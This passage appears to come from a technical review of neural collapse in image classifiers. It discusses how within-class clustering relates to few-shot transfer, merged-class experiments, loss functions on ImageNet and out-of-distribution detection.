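A year later, in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, Galanti, György and Hutter (2022) pointed out a flaw in their own argument, which is that the average CDNV over pairs of target classes can be very large even when the few-shot error is very small. Suppose 99 pairs of classes have a CDNV of 0.01 and one pair, whose centres almost coincide, has a CDNV of 100. The average is about 1.01, too large for the bound to guarantee anything. Yet a classifier that guesses on that one pair and is always right on the others has an error rate of only 0.5%. If the pool contains infinitely many classes and the representations have limited length, some centres must be arbitrarily close together, so no minimum distance Δ exists and the average CDNV can be infinite.

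The new proof does not use the target CDNV. It uses a hypothetical test of few-shot learning on the source classes, with n examples of each class and near misses counted as partial errors. A network that does well on this test across many source classes will probably do well on new classes from the same pool. The proof then shows that a low CDNV on the source training data leads to a low error on the test.

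Passing the test doesn't require a low CDNV, though. In an example from the paper, the points of each class lie on a circle around the class centre, with a radius one quarter of the distance between the two centres. A nearest-centre classifier with the right centres classifies every point correctly by a wide margin. But the CDNV is 0.0625, and with five examples the earlier bound then gives a useless limit of 1.2.

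In their abstract, Galanti and colleagues call this the first transfer bound that is "non-vacuous in the few-shot setting". The bound does go to zero as the source data grows, even if n stays small, but it is vacuous for a realistic network. For a plain 28-layer network with 256-dimensional representations, 64 source classes and two target classes, one term of the bound is above 9,000 even on the most favourable assumption about the weights, and tighter clusters don't reduce it. Bringing that term below 1 would take about 30 billion source classes. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are loose and describe them as a "proof of concept". The theory explains how collapse could lead to good few-shot learning, but nobody can use it to calculate how well a given network will do.

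### The experiments

The experiments are more persuasive than the bounds. Galanti and colleagues trained wide residual networks, and convolutional networks without skip connections, on between 5 and 60 randomly chosen source classes. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Source classes available | Target classes | How the classes were divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet | Photographs, 84 × 84 pixels | 64 | 20 | At random |
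| CIFAR-FS | Small photographs from CIFAR-100 | 64 | 20 | At random |
| FC-100 | Small photographs from CIFAR-100 | 60 | 20 | By broad category |
| EMNIST | Handwritten characters | 35 | 12 | At random |

After training, they froze each network and gave it tasks with five target classes each. For each task they fitted a linear classifier by ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus a penalty on large weights, and tested it on 100 new images per class. They averaged the results over 100 tasks and 20 random initializations.

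This simple method was competitive, though rarely the best. With five examples per class on Mini-ImageNet, it reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for MetaOptNet, a method designed for few-shot learning. With one example per class on FC-100, it beat MetaOptNet, 45.0% to 41.1%. Guessing would give 20% on both tests.

As the theory predicts, the CDNV fell during training on both the source training images and new images of the source classes. Collapse also occurred in the target classes, but their CDNV stayed relatively large, except on EMNIST. Networks with a lower CDNV on the target classes had better few-shot accuracy.

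Networks trained on more classes had looser source clusters, because a task with more classes is harder to fit, but they had tighter target clusters and better few-shot accuracy. Ranking the trained networks by how tightly their training classes cluster would therefore nearly reverse their ranking by few-shot accuracy.

This is consistent with the theory, which bounds target CDNV by the source CDNV plus terms that shrink as the number of source classes grows. Evidently the shrinking terms mattered more. But in that case the predictor was the number of source classes, which is known from the training set without measuring any geometry.

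An experiment with the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is evidence that the reversal is not an artefact of comparing networks trained on different classes. Galanti and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-FS and EMNIST experiments with four learning rates, from 1/16 down to 1/1024, for each number of classes. Lower learning rates tended to give tighter clusters on the source classes, for both training and test images, but looser clusters on the target classes and worse few-shot accuracy. Galanti and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the source classes. Since the CDNV was also lower on test images, this would have to be a kind of overfitting that doesn't show up on new images of the source classes.

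Few-shot accuracy also depends on when training stops. When Galanti and colleagues lowered the learning rate in stages, accuracy peaked shortly after the first reduction, at about 16,000 steps on CIFAR-FS and 20,000 on Mini-ImageNet. The target CDNV reached its minimum at around the same time, then rose slightly as accuracy slipped. To choose a stopping point without target data, they used accuracy on test images of the source classes, not clustering. This raised five-example accuracy on Mini-ImageNet from 72.4% to 74.7%.

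The layer below the final one had looser clusters than the final layer on both source and target classes and, as the hypothesis would predict, gave lower few-shot accuracy.

### Source collapse and target collapse

In *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied the two kinds of clustering separately and across a wider range of networks. They trained ResNet-50 networks on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, varying the data augmentation and the strength of adversarial training, which uses images slightly altered to fool the network. They fitted linear probes on four other datasets: CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals), aircraft models, textures, and breeds of cats and dogs.

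Lower NC1 on CIFAR-10, meaning tighter clusters, was associated with higher probe accuracy on all four datasets, and the relationship was nearly linear. The same tendency appeared among public networks trained on ImageNet, with NC1 measured on each downstream dataset.

Among the CIFAR-100 networks, the correlation became weaker when Li and colleagues measured NC1 on the same dataset as the accuracy, which fits poorly with a causal reading. If tight clusters of aircraft make aircraft easy to classify, NC1 on aircraft should predict accuracy on aircraft better than NC1 on CIFAR-10 does, but it predicted it less well. Li and colleagues suggest that NC1 is less sensitive when its values are large, as they are on the harder datasets. Another possible explanation is that NC1 on CIFAR-10 reflects a network's general quality, which helps on every dataset.

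Li and colleagues argue for measuring NC1 on the target training examples instead of accuracy. A classifier may overfit those examples, which makes its accuracy on them misleading, but they say NC1 remains informative without a held-out test set. In their experiment with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, NC1 on the training examples tracked test accuracy across several datasets, while training accuracy did not. The experiment compared datasets for a single network, so it doesn't show that NC1 can be used to choose between networks. Users can also avoid the overfitting problem by holding back some of the labelled examples and measuring accuracy on those.

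Li and colleagues found the opposite for the source data, where looser clusters went with better transfer, up to a point. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 with different losses and then probed on CIFAR-10. The contrastive loss pulls together representations of the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. A projection head is one or more extra layers that sit between the representation and the loss during training and are discarded afterward.

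| Training loss | NC1 on CIFAR-100 (source) | Probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.001 | 54.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.771 | 71.2% |
| Supervised contrastive, linear projection head | 0.792 | 69.9% |
| Supervised contrastive, two-layer projection head | 2.991 | 79.5% |

The network with almost perfect source collapse transferred worst by a wide margin. Loose clusters don't reliably indicate good transfer either, since an untrained network has very loose ones and transfers badly. In the experiments with augmentation and adversarial training, the benefit of looser clusters stopped at an NC1 of about 1.0, while in another setup it continued past 2.0. Li and colleagues found no general rule for where the benefit stops. A practitioner who measures a source NC1 of 1.5 therefore can't tell whether a lower or a higher value would be better.

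Even for target classes, tighter clusters do not always mean higher test accuracy once fine-tuning changes the network itself. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two public networks in several ways, for eight combinations of network and dataset. Full fine-tuning gave the tightest clusters on the target training examples in all eight, but the highest test accuracy in only five. For ResNet-50 on cats and dogs, it lowered NC1 from 1.49 to 0.12, but test accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 90.9% for a linear probe. Full fine-tuning trains the network on the target examples, and a network can cluster its training examples tightly without improving on new images.

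### Geometric complexity

If source clustering points the wrong way, some other property of the source representations may do better. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, propose geometric complexity, which is a measure of how strongly the representation reacts to small changes in the input. For a representation h(x), it is

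GC = average of ‖∇h(x)‖² over the inputs x

where ∇h(x) collects the rates at which each number in the representation changes with each pixel. Computing it takes no labels, and a small sample of inputs is enough for a stable estimate.

The Poincaré inequality links geometric complexity to clustering. It holds for many distributions and bounds the variance of a function by a constant c times its geometric complexity, so a function that changes slowly everywhere can't spread its outputs far apart. In one dimension, if h(x) = ax and the inputs have variance s², then the geometric complexity is a² and the variance of h is a²s², so the inequality holds with c = s². Munn and colleagues use the inequality to replace the variances in the CDNV with geometric complexity, first for the source classes and then in the 2021 bound for target classes.

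They tested the idea on CIFAR-FS with a ResNet-18. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger weight penalties each lowered the geometric complexity on the source data, tightened the target clusters and raised accuracy with five examples per class. They report a similar experiment on Mini-ImageNet with VGG-16.

Like Galanti and colleagues, Munn and colleagues found that higher learning rates gave tighter target clusters and better few-shot accuracy. But Munn and colleagues found that a higher learning rate also tightened the source clusters, in a VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-10, whereas Galanti and colleagues found that it loosened them. The architectures, datasets and perhaps the ranges of learning rates differ, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

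Geometric complexity depends on scale in the same way as raw variance, so using it as a marker to compare different architectures could be meaningless without some correction. The full bound corrects for scale by dividing by squared distances between class centres, but finding those centres requires source labels. Like Sakamoto and Sato's rescaled variance, geometric complexity is also zero for a useless network that maps every input to the same point.

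The constant c is also hard to estimate. Munn and colleagues put it at about 1,000 by comparing the two sides of their own inequality, then used this value to show that a related bound on test error is fairly tight. An independent estimate of c would have made this a stronger check.

### When the target classes are of a different kind

Suppose a network trained mostly on animals has to classify aircraft. Collapse on the animal training set can still carry over to new pictures of the same kinds of animals, and a nearest-centre classifier will still do well on the aircraft if they happen to form tight clusters. But the source and target classes no longer come from one distribution, as both versions of the proof require, so neither version shows that tight clusters of animals lead to tight clusters of aircraft.

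The fine-tuning experiments of Li and colleagues include a similar case. Before any fine-tuning, the same public ResNet-50 had an NC1 of 1.49 on breeds of cats and dogs and 19.84 on aircraft models. Linear probes reached 90.9% on the breeds and 44.8% on the aircraft. The gap may arise because ImageNet, the usual training set for such networks, contains many dog breeds, or aircraft models may simply be harder to tell apart. Whatever the reason, the source clusters were identical in both cases, so they could not have predicted the gap.

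CIFAR-FS and FC-100 come closer to a controlled comparison, because both use images from CIFAR-100. CIFAR-FS divides the classes at random, so the shared-distribution premise holds. FC-100 keeps whole categories together, so its target classes come from four broad categories absent from training. With five examples per class, the best configuration of Galanti and colleagues reached 82.9% accuracy on CIFAR-FS and 56.9% on FC-100.

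Part of that gap comes from the similarity of classes within each FC-100 task rather than from the unfamiliar categories. The 20 target classes of FC-100 come in four groups of five related classes, so a random five-class task contains on average about two pairs from the same group, compared with about 0.4 on CIFAR-FS. The FC-100 tasks would therefore be harder for any network, even one trained on all the categories. To separate the two causes, someone would have to train one network on related categories and another on unrelated ones, then test both on the same tasks.

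Munn and colleagues try to avoid requiring a close match between source and target by making a more specific assumption, that each target class is an equal mixture of source classes. The class "dog", for example, would consist of the breeds the network trained on. The centres of the target classes then can't coincide, because each is an average of source centres that collapse has spaced evenly. They concede that the condition is "hard to verify in practice".

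Collapse of the source classes also doesn't produce tight target clusters. Suppose the source breeds have collapsed to single, equally spaced points, and "dog" and "cat" each combine ten different breeds. Dog images then sit at ten separate points, and the CDNV between dogs and cats is 4.5, although every source CDNV is zero. A nearest-centre classifier with the exact class centres would still classify every image correctly. With only five examples per class, though, there is a 59% chance that a new animal belongs to a breed missing from the examples. The classifier can only guess on those animals, so it would be wrong about 30% of the time overall.

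The opposite mismatch is worse, where the network was trained with "dog" as one class and the user wants to separate breeds. Complete collapse removes the differences between breeds, and no number of labelled examples can bring them back. Hui and colleagues raised this objection to the whole approach.

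## Networks trained on merged classes

Hui and colleagues tested the objection that collapse erases differences within a class by training networks on merged classes, such as a single "animal" class that includes cats and horses. If only the training images collapsed, the network could still represent new cats and horses differently, so they first checked whether collapse extends to new images.

### Collapse on training data and on new data

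Hui and colleagues define three versions of NC1, each for a training set of fixed size as the number of training steps goes to infinity.

- Train collapse: the representation of every training example converges to a single point for its class.
- Weak test collapse: the representation of every new example converges to one of k points, where k is the number of classes. It may be the point for the wrong class.
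- Strong test collapse: the representation of every new example converges to the point for its correct class, meaning the class that the best possible classifier would choose.

Hui and colleagues require both kinds of test collapse to occur for training sets of every size. They don't count collapse that appears only as the training set grows without limit, so they don't accept the finding of Galanti and colleagues that collapse extends to new examples and new classes.

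Strong test collapse cannot meet this requirement. Under strong test collapse, a network trained on ten photographs would have to classify new photographs as well as the best possible classifier, since each photograph's representation would reveal its correct class. But with ten classes, ten random photographs would almost certainly leave out at least one class.

Weak test collapse is possible but unlikely, because the network would have to map a continuous range of inputs to a few isolated points. Adding layers that replace the representation with a code for the predicted class can force it. These layers leave all predictions unchanged, including the wrong ones, so weak test collapse doesn't imply good accuracy. The experiments with random labels showed that train collapse doesn't imply it either.

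Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets for 80,000 steps each, and measured collapse as the variance within classes divided by the variance between class centres. For the weak form, they located the centres with k-means, which groups points around k centres without using labels. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio approached zero on the training images but not on the test images, under either definition. The test ratio did not become negligible for any combination of network and dataset. Even the training ratio stayed clearly above zero in some cases on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10.

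They also varied the amount of training data from 12,500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. With more training data, the training images clustered more loosely, the test images clustered more tightly, and accuracy improved. A VGG-11 trained on parts of Fashion-MNIST showed the same clustering pattern. Ranking these networks by how tightly their training images cluster would therefore put the least accurate ones first.

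Hui and colleagues point out that this ranking depends on when training stops. They stopped each run when the training loss reached 10⁻⁶, but they would expect every network to collapse completely on its training set if training continued indefinitely. Clustering on the training set could then no longer rank the networks.

They also warn against attributing the better accuracy to the tighter test clusters, arguing that any network with fewer test errors must have lower test variance. The warning is reasonable, but the argument is too strong, because variance in directions that the classifier ignores causes no errors.

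Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, prove that a three-layer network can reach train collapse and still have vanishing test loss when the classes are well separated in the input data.

### The 20% limit

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes. Suppose someone merges them into two groups of five and trains a network to tell the groups apart, and the network shows weak test collapse, meaning that it maps every new image to one of two points. A classifier trained on the frozen representations to recover the original ten classes must give all images at a point the same label, so it can use at most two of the ten labels. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 20%, even with more labelled examples or a more complex classifier.

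The same reasoning gives a limit of 50% when ten classes become five, and 20% when a hundred become twenty.

The argument is valid, but it assumes test collapse, which Hui and colleagues did not find in any of their measurements. Train collapse alone does not imply this limit. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a linear model trained with a supervised contrastive loss on classes that each contain two subclasses. Every solution that minimizes the loss maps all training examples of a class to one point, but some of these solutions still keep the subclasses of new examples almost perfectly separable. With the smallest-weight solution, however, no linear classifier on the representations can beat chance at telling the subclasses apart.

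This is possible because the inputs have far more dimensions than the training set has examples. The model can respond to the difference between subclasses and cancel that response on each training example by also responding to that example's particular noise. A new example has different noise, so the cancellation fails and the difference between subclasses reappears. Two networks can therefore both collapse completely on the training data and still differ as much as possible in what they retain about new images.

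### Fine-tuning from collapsed checkpoints

Hui and colleagues also ran transfer experiments with merged classes:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Three hidden layers of 1,024 units | ResNet-18 |
| Merged classes | Odd digits, even digits | Four kinds of vehicle, four kinds of animal |
| Images for training on merged classes | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Classes in the new task | 10 | 8 |
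| Images for fine-tuning | 500 | 10,000 |
| Test images | 100 | 2,000 |

The researchers saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, at different points in training and fine-tuned each one on the original classes. On both datasets, checkpoints with tighter clusters for training images from the merged classes had lower accuracy after fine-tuning.

The MNIST result is fairly noisy, since an accuracy of 90% on 100 test images has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Hui and colleagues also tried a range of learning rates for each checkpoint and reported the best test accuracy, which makes all the accuracies somewhat too high.

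Fine-tuning changed every layer in these experiments, so they don't test the 20% argument, which concerns frozen representations. A linear probe would have been the natural test, but Hui and colleagues left probes out because probing transferred much worse than fine-tuning.

That gap may arise partly because the lower layers keep more information, which fine-tuning can use but a probe on the last layer cannot. In a preliminary experiment on 1,000 MNIST images, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, the layer below it later and less, and the first layer least. They call this "cascading collapse" and leave open whether the lower layers would eventually collapse completely.

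A more serious problem is that the most collapsed checkpoints had also trained longest, and long training can make a network harder to retrain even without merged classes. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks to convergence on half of a dataset and then continued on all of it. These networks generalized worse than networks trained on all the data from the start, beginning with random weights. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (2021) repeated this kind of experiment on CIFAR-10 and found that more training in the first stage did more harm. With the Adam optimizer, the harm appeared after only 5 to 10 passes through the data, before the network had reached 100% training accuracy and so before the phase in which Papyan and colleagues described collapse. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reported that longer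 pretraining can also reduce language models' performance after fine-tuning.

Training time could therefore explain some or all of the drop in accuracy that Hui and colleagues attribute to collapse. Separating the two effects would require comparing networks that trained for the same length of time but collapsed to different degrees.

Xue and colleagues provide better evidence that training on merged classes removes information. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a supervised contrastive loss, using only the dataset's 20 broad categories as labels, and fitted linear probes for the 100 original classes during training. Probe accuracy rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the 20 categories did not fall. The network stays frozen while the probe trains, so the fall can't come from the network becoming harder to retrain. In their final comparison, a network trained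 with this loss reached 26.1% on the original classes, not far above the 20% maximum possible if the classes within each category had collapsed completely.

### Recovering ten classes from five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs without regard to meaning, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels for 350 epochs. The network collapsed by the usual measures, forming five symmetrically spaced clusters.

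Yang and colleagues then computed the average squared distance between the representations of each pair of original classes. Within a merged class, images of the same original class were closer to each other than to the other images. Airplanes, for example, were closer on average to other airplanes than to dogs, even though the network was trained to give both the same label. This structure appeared early in training, before the merged classes formed clusters, and was still visible at the end, including in a run of 1,000 epochs.

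To find out how much information remained, they tried to recover the original classes without using the original labels:

1. They took the training images of one merged class and reduced their representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. They split the resulting points into two groups with k-means.
3. After doing this for all five merged classes, they had ten groups, which they used as labels to train a linear probe on the original representations.
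4. They tested the probe on the CIFAR-10 test set. Since the groups had no names, they tried the possible ways of matching groups to classes and kept the best.

The probe reached more than 93% accuracy, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. Complete test collapse would have limited the probe to 50%. The groups came from training images, where collapse is strongest, so even representations that seemed collapsed contained enough information to tell the original classes apart.

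Yang and colleagues also prove a result of this kind for a simplified case. The data form four well-separated Gaussian clusters that share two labels, and the network has one hidden layer. After training, two examples from the same cluster have much more similar representations than two examples from different clusters with the same label. This happens because the hidden units come to respond more to the cluster means than to the noise in individual examples. The theorem covers a limited number of training steps and a linear approximation of the usual loss, so it doesn't show that the structure would persist under unlimited training.

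The recovery also depends on which classes share a label. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, bicycles stayed mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, although both pairs were separate from less similar classes in their categories. Merging the 100 classes at random gave much clearer separation. This matters in practice because people usually give similar things one label, and the new task is then to separate them.

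The fine structure also depends on the architecture. DenseNet showed the same structure as ResNet, but a VGG network showed none, even early in training. Yang and colleagues have no explanation for this difference.

### How both results can hold

Hui and colleagues compared checkpoints, whereas Yang and colleagues measured the information left at the end of training. A representation could lose information as it collapses and still keep enough for 93% accuracy. The merged classes also differed. Hui and colleagues put four kinds of animal under one label in their CIFAR-10 experiment, and the CIFAR-100 results suggest that a network is more likely to blur together similar classes than airplanes and dogs.

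The 20% limit and the 93% accuracy are compatible because the limit applies only under complete collapse, which real networks don't reach. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that Papyan and colleagues originally measured a ratio of within-class to between-class variance of around 10⁻⁴ on MNIST but above 1 on a subset of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 during standard training runs on two image and two text datasets. NC1 dropped in the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, and its final values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

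Even very small variation within a merged class can be enough to separate its original classes. Suppose the centres of two merged classes are 10 units apart. Each merged class contains two equally common original classes, whose centres are 0.02 units apart and whose variance is 10⁻⁶ each. The CDNV between the merged classes is then about 10⁻⁶, small enough to count as collapse. But the CDNV between two original classes in the same merged class is only 0.0025, and by Chebyshev's inequality a nearest-centre classifier would confuse at most 1% of their examples.

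A linear probe can separate these original classes too, but it needs weights about 500 times as large as it would need to separate the merged classes by the same margin. A probe with a strong penalty on large weights, or one trained only briefly, could fail to separate the original classes, so poor probe accuracy doesn't prove that the information is gone.

Sakamoto and Sato derive a limit on how much information small variation can carry. They add Gaussian noise to the representation, because without noise the amount of information can be infinite. If V is the within-class variance and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each dimension, both measured relative to the length of the longest representation, then

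information about the input beyond its label ≤ V / (2σ²)

Telling two equally common subclasses apart with certainty takes about 0.69 nats of information. The inequality rules this out only if V is below about 0.00014 when σ = 0.01, or below about 0.0000014 when σ = 0.001. A small variance therefore limits the information only if it is small compared with the noise, and rounding in a computer usually adds very little noise.

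### Equal variance with different information

The inequality gives only an upper limit, and a representation can have a large variance and still contain nothing useful about the subclasses. In the example with two original classes 0.02 units apart, suppose we randomly shuffle the positions of the images within each merged class. The set of points is unchanged, so the variance, the CDNV between merged classes and NC1 all stay the same. But an image's position no longer depends on its original class, so a probe can do no better than chance at separating the two original classes on new images.

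*Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) argues that transfer depends on how the representations within a class are arranged, as well as how spread out they are. It compares two networks that both spread out the representations within each class but differ by 35.4 percentage points in accuracy on the original classes. The more accurate network was trained with data augmentation and the other was not. Augmentation can help in other ways, so the arrangement may not account for the whole difference.

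Their other results also show that the label scheme alone is a poor predictor of how much information about the original classes survives. With a supervised contrastive loss and only two labels, animal and vehicle, a linear probe reached 51.8% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, far above the 20% limit but well below the 77.6% for a contrastive loss that uses no labels. With the 20 categories of CIFAR-100, the supervised loss gave 56.1% on the 100 original classes, more than twice the 26.1% that Xue and colleagues report for the same kind of loss and the same categories. Training length may partly explain this difference, since Xue and colleagues found that probe accuracy falls late in training.

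A more informative measurement compares distances within a merged class. In experiments on synthetic data, Yang and colleagues take the average squared distance between examples of different original classes that share a label, and divide it by the average squared distance between examples of the same original class. A ratio near 1 means the original classes are mixed together. In the example above, the ratio falls from about 201 to about 1 after the shuffling, although the variance stays the same.

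Like the target CDNV, this ratio requires labels for the new task, so it is of little use for predicting transfer in advance. With only the merged labels, one can still look for clusters inside each class, as Yang and colleagues did with t-SNE. But those clusters might reflect the photographs' background or lighting rather than the new task's classes.

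## Changing the training to tighten or loosen clusters

If looser clusters make a network transfer better, training that loosens the clusters should improve transfer. Han and colleagues ran the equivalent test on the training distribution and found that suppressing the clusters left accuracy unchanged. For transfer to new classes, most experiments of this kind have found that tighter clusters on the source classes go with worse transfer. But a change to the training rarely affects only the clusters, and in some of these experiments transfer changed a great deal while clustering hardly changed.

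### Nine losses on ImageNet

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses, eight networks with each loss. The baseline was ordinary cross-entropy. Some alternatives add regularization, such as label smoothing or dropout. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the right class to the others. Dropout randomly zeroes part of the final-layer representation during training. Other alternatives change how the network computes its scores. Cosine softmax, for example, uses only the angle between the representation and each class's weight vector.

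To measure clustering, they define an index of class separation:

R² = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance between any two examples)

Distance here means 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two representations. The index, R², is 1 if every class has shrunk to a single direction, so higher values mean tighter clusters, whereas for CDNV and NC1 lower values do. For representations scaled to the same length, an R² of 0.349 means that the variance within classes is about 1.9 times the variance between them, and an R² of 0.845 means that it is about 0.18 times.

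The table shows R² on the ImageNet training images, linear-probe accuracy on two of the eight target datasets, and average accuracy on all eight after full fine-tuning.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | R² | Probe, car models | Probe, cats and dogs | Fine-tuned, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 92.0% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
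| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 92.5% | 86.3% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 54.7% | 92.6% | 86.4% |
| Logit normalization | 77.8% | 0.517 | 45.4% | 92.0% | 85.2% |
| Extra weight penalty on the classifier | 77.7% | 0.572 | 50.3% | 92.4% | 86.4% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.601 | 48.3% | 92.3% | 86.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.1% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

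All eight alternatives separated the ImageNet classes more than cross-entropy did, and all but squared error gave a statistically significant gain in ImageNet accuracy. But cross-entropy gave the best probes on most target datasets. Across the losses, the rank correlation between R² and average probe accuracy was −0.93. However, logit normalization had looser clusters than the logit penalty but did worse on cars.

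The cat and dog dataset is an exception. Of its 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet classes, and slightly tighter clusters did slightly better on it. Kornblith and colleagues then refitted the classifier for the original 1,000 ImageNet classes, using 40,000 images that the networks had not trained on. Cross-entropy did worst on this task, and losses that separated the classes more did substantially better. They conclude that the tightly clustered networks had overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images. Tight clusters help when the target classes are the same as the training classes.

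Full fine-tuning removed nearly all the differences between losses. The best loss beat cross-entropy by 0.2 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. The choice of loss had changed only about the last third of the network, and fine-tuning alters those layers a lot anyway.

### One loss at several temperatures

The nine losses differ in many ways besides how tightly they cluster representations, so Kornblith and colleagues also trained with cosine softmax alone and varied its temperature, a number that divides the scores before the network turns them into probabilities. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the temperature sets how much a given angle counts. If the right class leads by 0.1 in cosine, its score leads by 10 at a temperature of 0.01 but by only 1.25 at 0.08. The network therefore has to point its representations much more precisely at the class's weight vector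 to be equally confident at the higher temperature.

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | R² | Average probe accuracy on eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 76.0% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 74.9% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 69.7% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 58.9% |

Between 0.04 and 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed the same while R² rose by 0.21 and average probe accuracy fell by almost 11 points. Better performance on the source task therefore can't explain the worse transfer. This is the paper's strongest evidence that something about the geometry matters for transfer.

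Temperature may act through something other than tightness, though. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, studied networks that start training with unusually small class scores, which has the same effect as a high temperature. These networks used fewer dimensions. For a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-100, the matrix of class scores had a rank (the number of independent directions) of 59, compared with 99 in normal training. Neural collapse predicts 99, one less than the number of classes, so these networks compressed their representations in a different way.

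Their final layers also transferred worse. In the normal ResNet-18, a linear probe on out-of-distribution data lost 19% of its accuracy from the best layer to the last, and with small initial scores it lost 50%. This loss in the last layers is called the tunnel effect. A network with tight clusters in 99 dimensions and one with looser clusters in 59 could both transfer badly, for different reasons, and R² would detect the problem only in the first.

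### A spread-out encoder and a collapsed projector

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, argue that new-class transfer and OOD detection need opposite geometries. Transfer benefits from varied representations and detection from collapsed ones. They therefore build a network with one representation for each task:

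1. An encoder, such as a VGG17, turns the image into a list of 512 numbers. Linear probes for new classes use this list.
2. A projector of two layers turns the 512 numbers into 2,048 and then back into 512, which it scales to length 1. Its weights have the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse from the start, and training never changes them.
3. A linear classifier on top of the projector assigns the training classes. Detection uses its scores.

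The final-layer representation of the whole network is thus the projector's output, and the encoder's output comes from an earlier layer.

To keep the encoder from collapsing, Harun and colleagues add an entropy penalty to the loss. Differential entropy measures how spread out a continuous distribution is, and it goes to minus infinity if every class shrinks to a point. They estimate it from the distance between each example and its nearest neighbour in the current batch, after scaling the representations to length 1. Leaving out constants, the penalty is

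−(average of log d), where d is an example's distance to its nearest neighbour

The training loss is cross-entropy plus 0.05 times this penalty. The penalty doesn't use labels, but a batch of 512 images from 100 classes has about five images of each class. Once clusters form, an image's nearest neighbour usually belongs to the same class, so the penalty pushes the two apart.

Complete collapse would make the penalty infinite, but shrinking every nearest-neighbour distance by a factor of 1,000 adds only about 0.35 to the loss, so the penalty does little to prevent tight clusters. The accompanying proof shows that the penalty rules out complete collapse, but only the experiments test whether looser clusters transfer better.

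Harun and colleagues also replaced the encoder's batch normalization with group normalization and a similar rescaling of the weights. Batch normalization rescales each feature using statistics from the current batch of images, while group normalization uses statistics from a single image. They reasoned that statistics from the training data may not suit data from elsewhere.

They trained on 100 ImageNet classes and tested on eight other datasets, including flowers, birds, aircraft and small everyday photographs. Most of the test classes are new, but boxers and Chihuahuas appear in both the training set and the pet dataset. For detection, they set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images and report the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepts.

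| Network | Layer | NC1 | New-class error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Encoder | 2.175 | 41.85% | 87.62% |
| VGG17 | Projector | 0.393 | 66.36% | 65.10% |
| ResNet18 | Encoder | 1.762 | 47.72% | 86.17% |
| ResNet18 | Projector | 0.341 | 63.08% | 69.70% |
| ViT-Tiny | Encoder | 5.769 | 52.63% | 90.89% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.748 | 63.53% | 83.16% |

In all three networks, the collapsed layer was better at detecting unfamiliar images, and the spread-out layer was better for new classes. Detection was still poor. Even with the VGG17 projector, the detector accepted about two thirds of unfamiliar images as familiar, including 99% of the aircraft.

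Harun and colleagues also measured the other layers of the VGG17. Across layers and four of the datasets, NC1 correlated at −0.60 with new-class error and 0.77 with detection error. Layers with looser clusters therefore tended to transfer better but were worse for detection.

As in any comparison of layers, the cause could be depth rather than collapse. The projector, for example, can only transform the encoder's output. Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet, where layers with lower NC1 had higher probe accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, they measured NC1 on CIFAR-10 rather than on the source classes.

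### Why detection gains from tight clusters

A detector draws a boundary around the familiar images and flags anything outside it. If 95% of the familiar images lie within 1 unit of their class centre, the detector can accept them and still flag an unfamiliar image 3 units from the nearest centre. But if the familiar images are so spread out that the boundary must be 4 units from each centre to include 95% of them, the detector will accept the unfamiliar image too.

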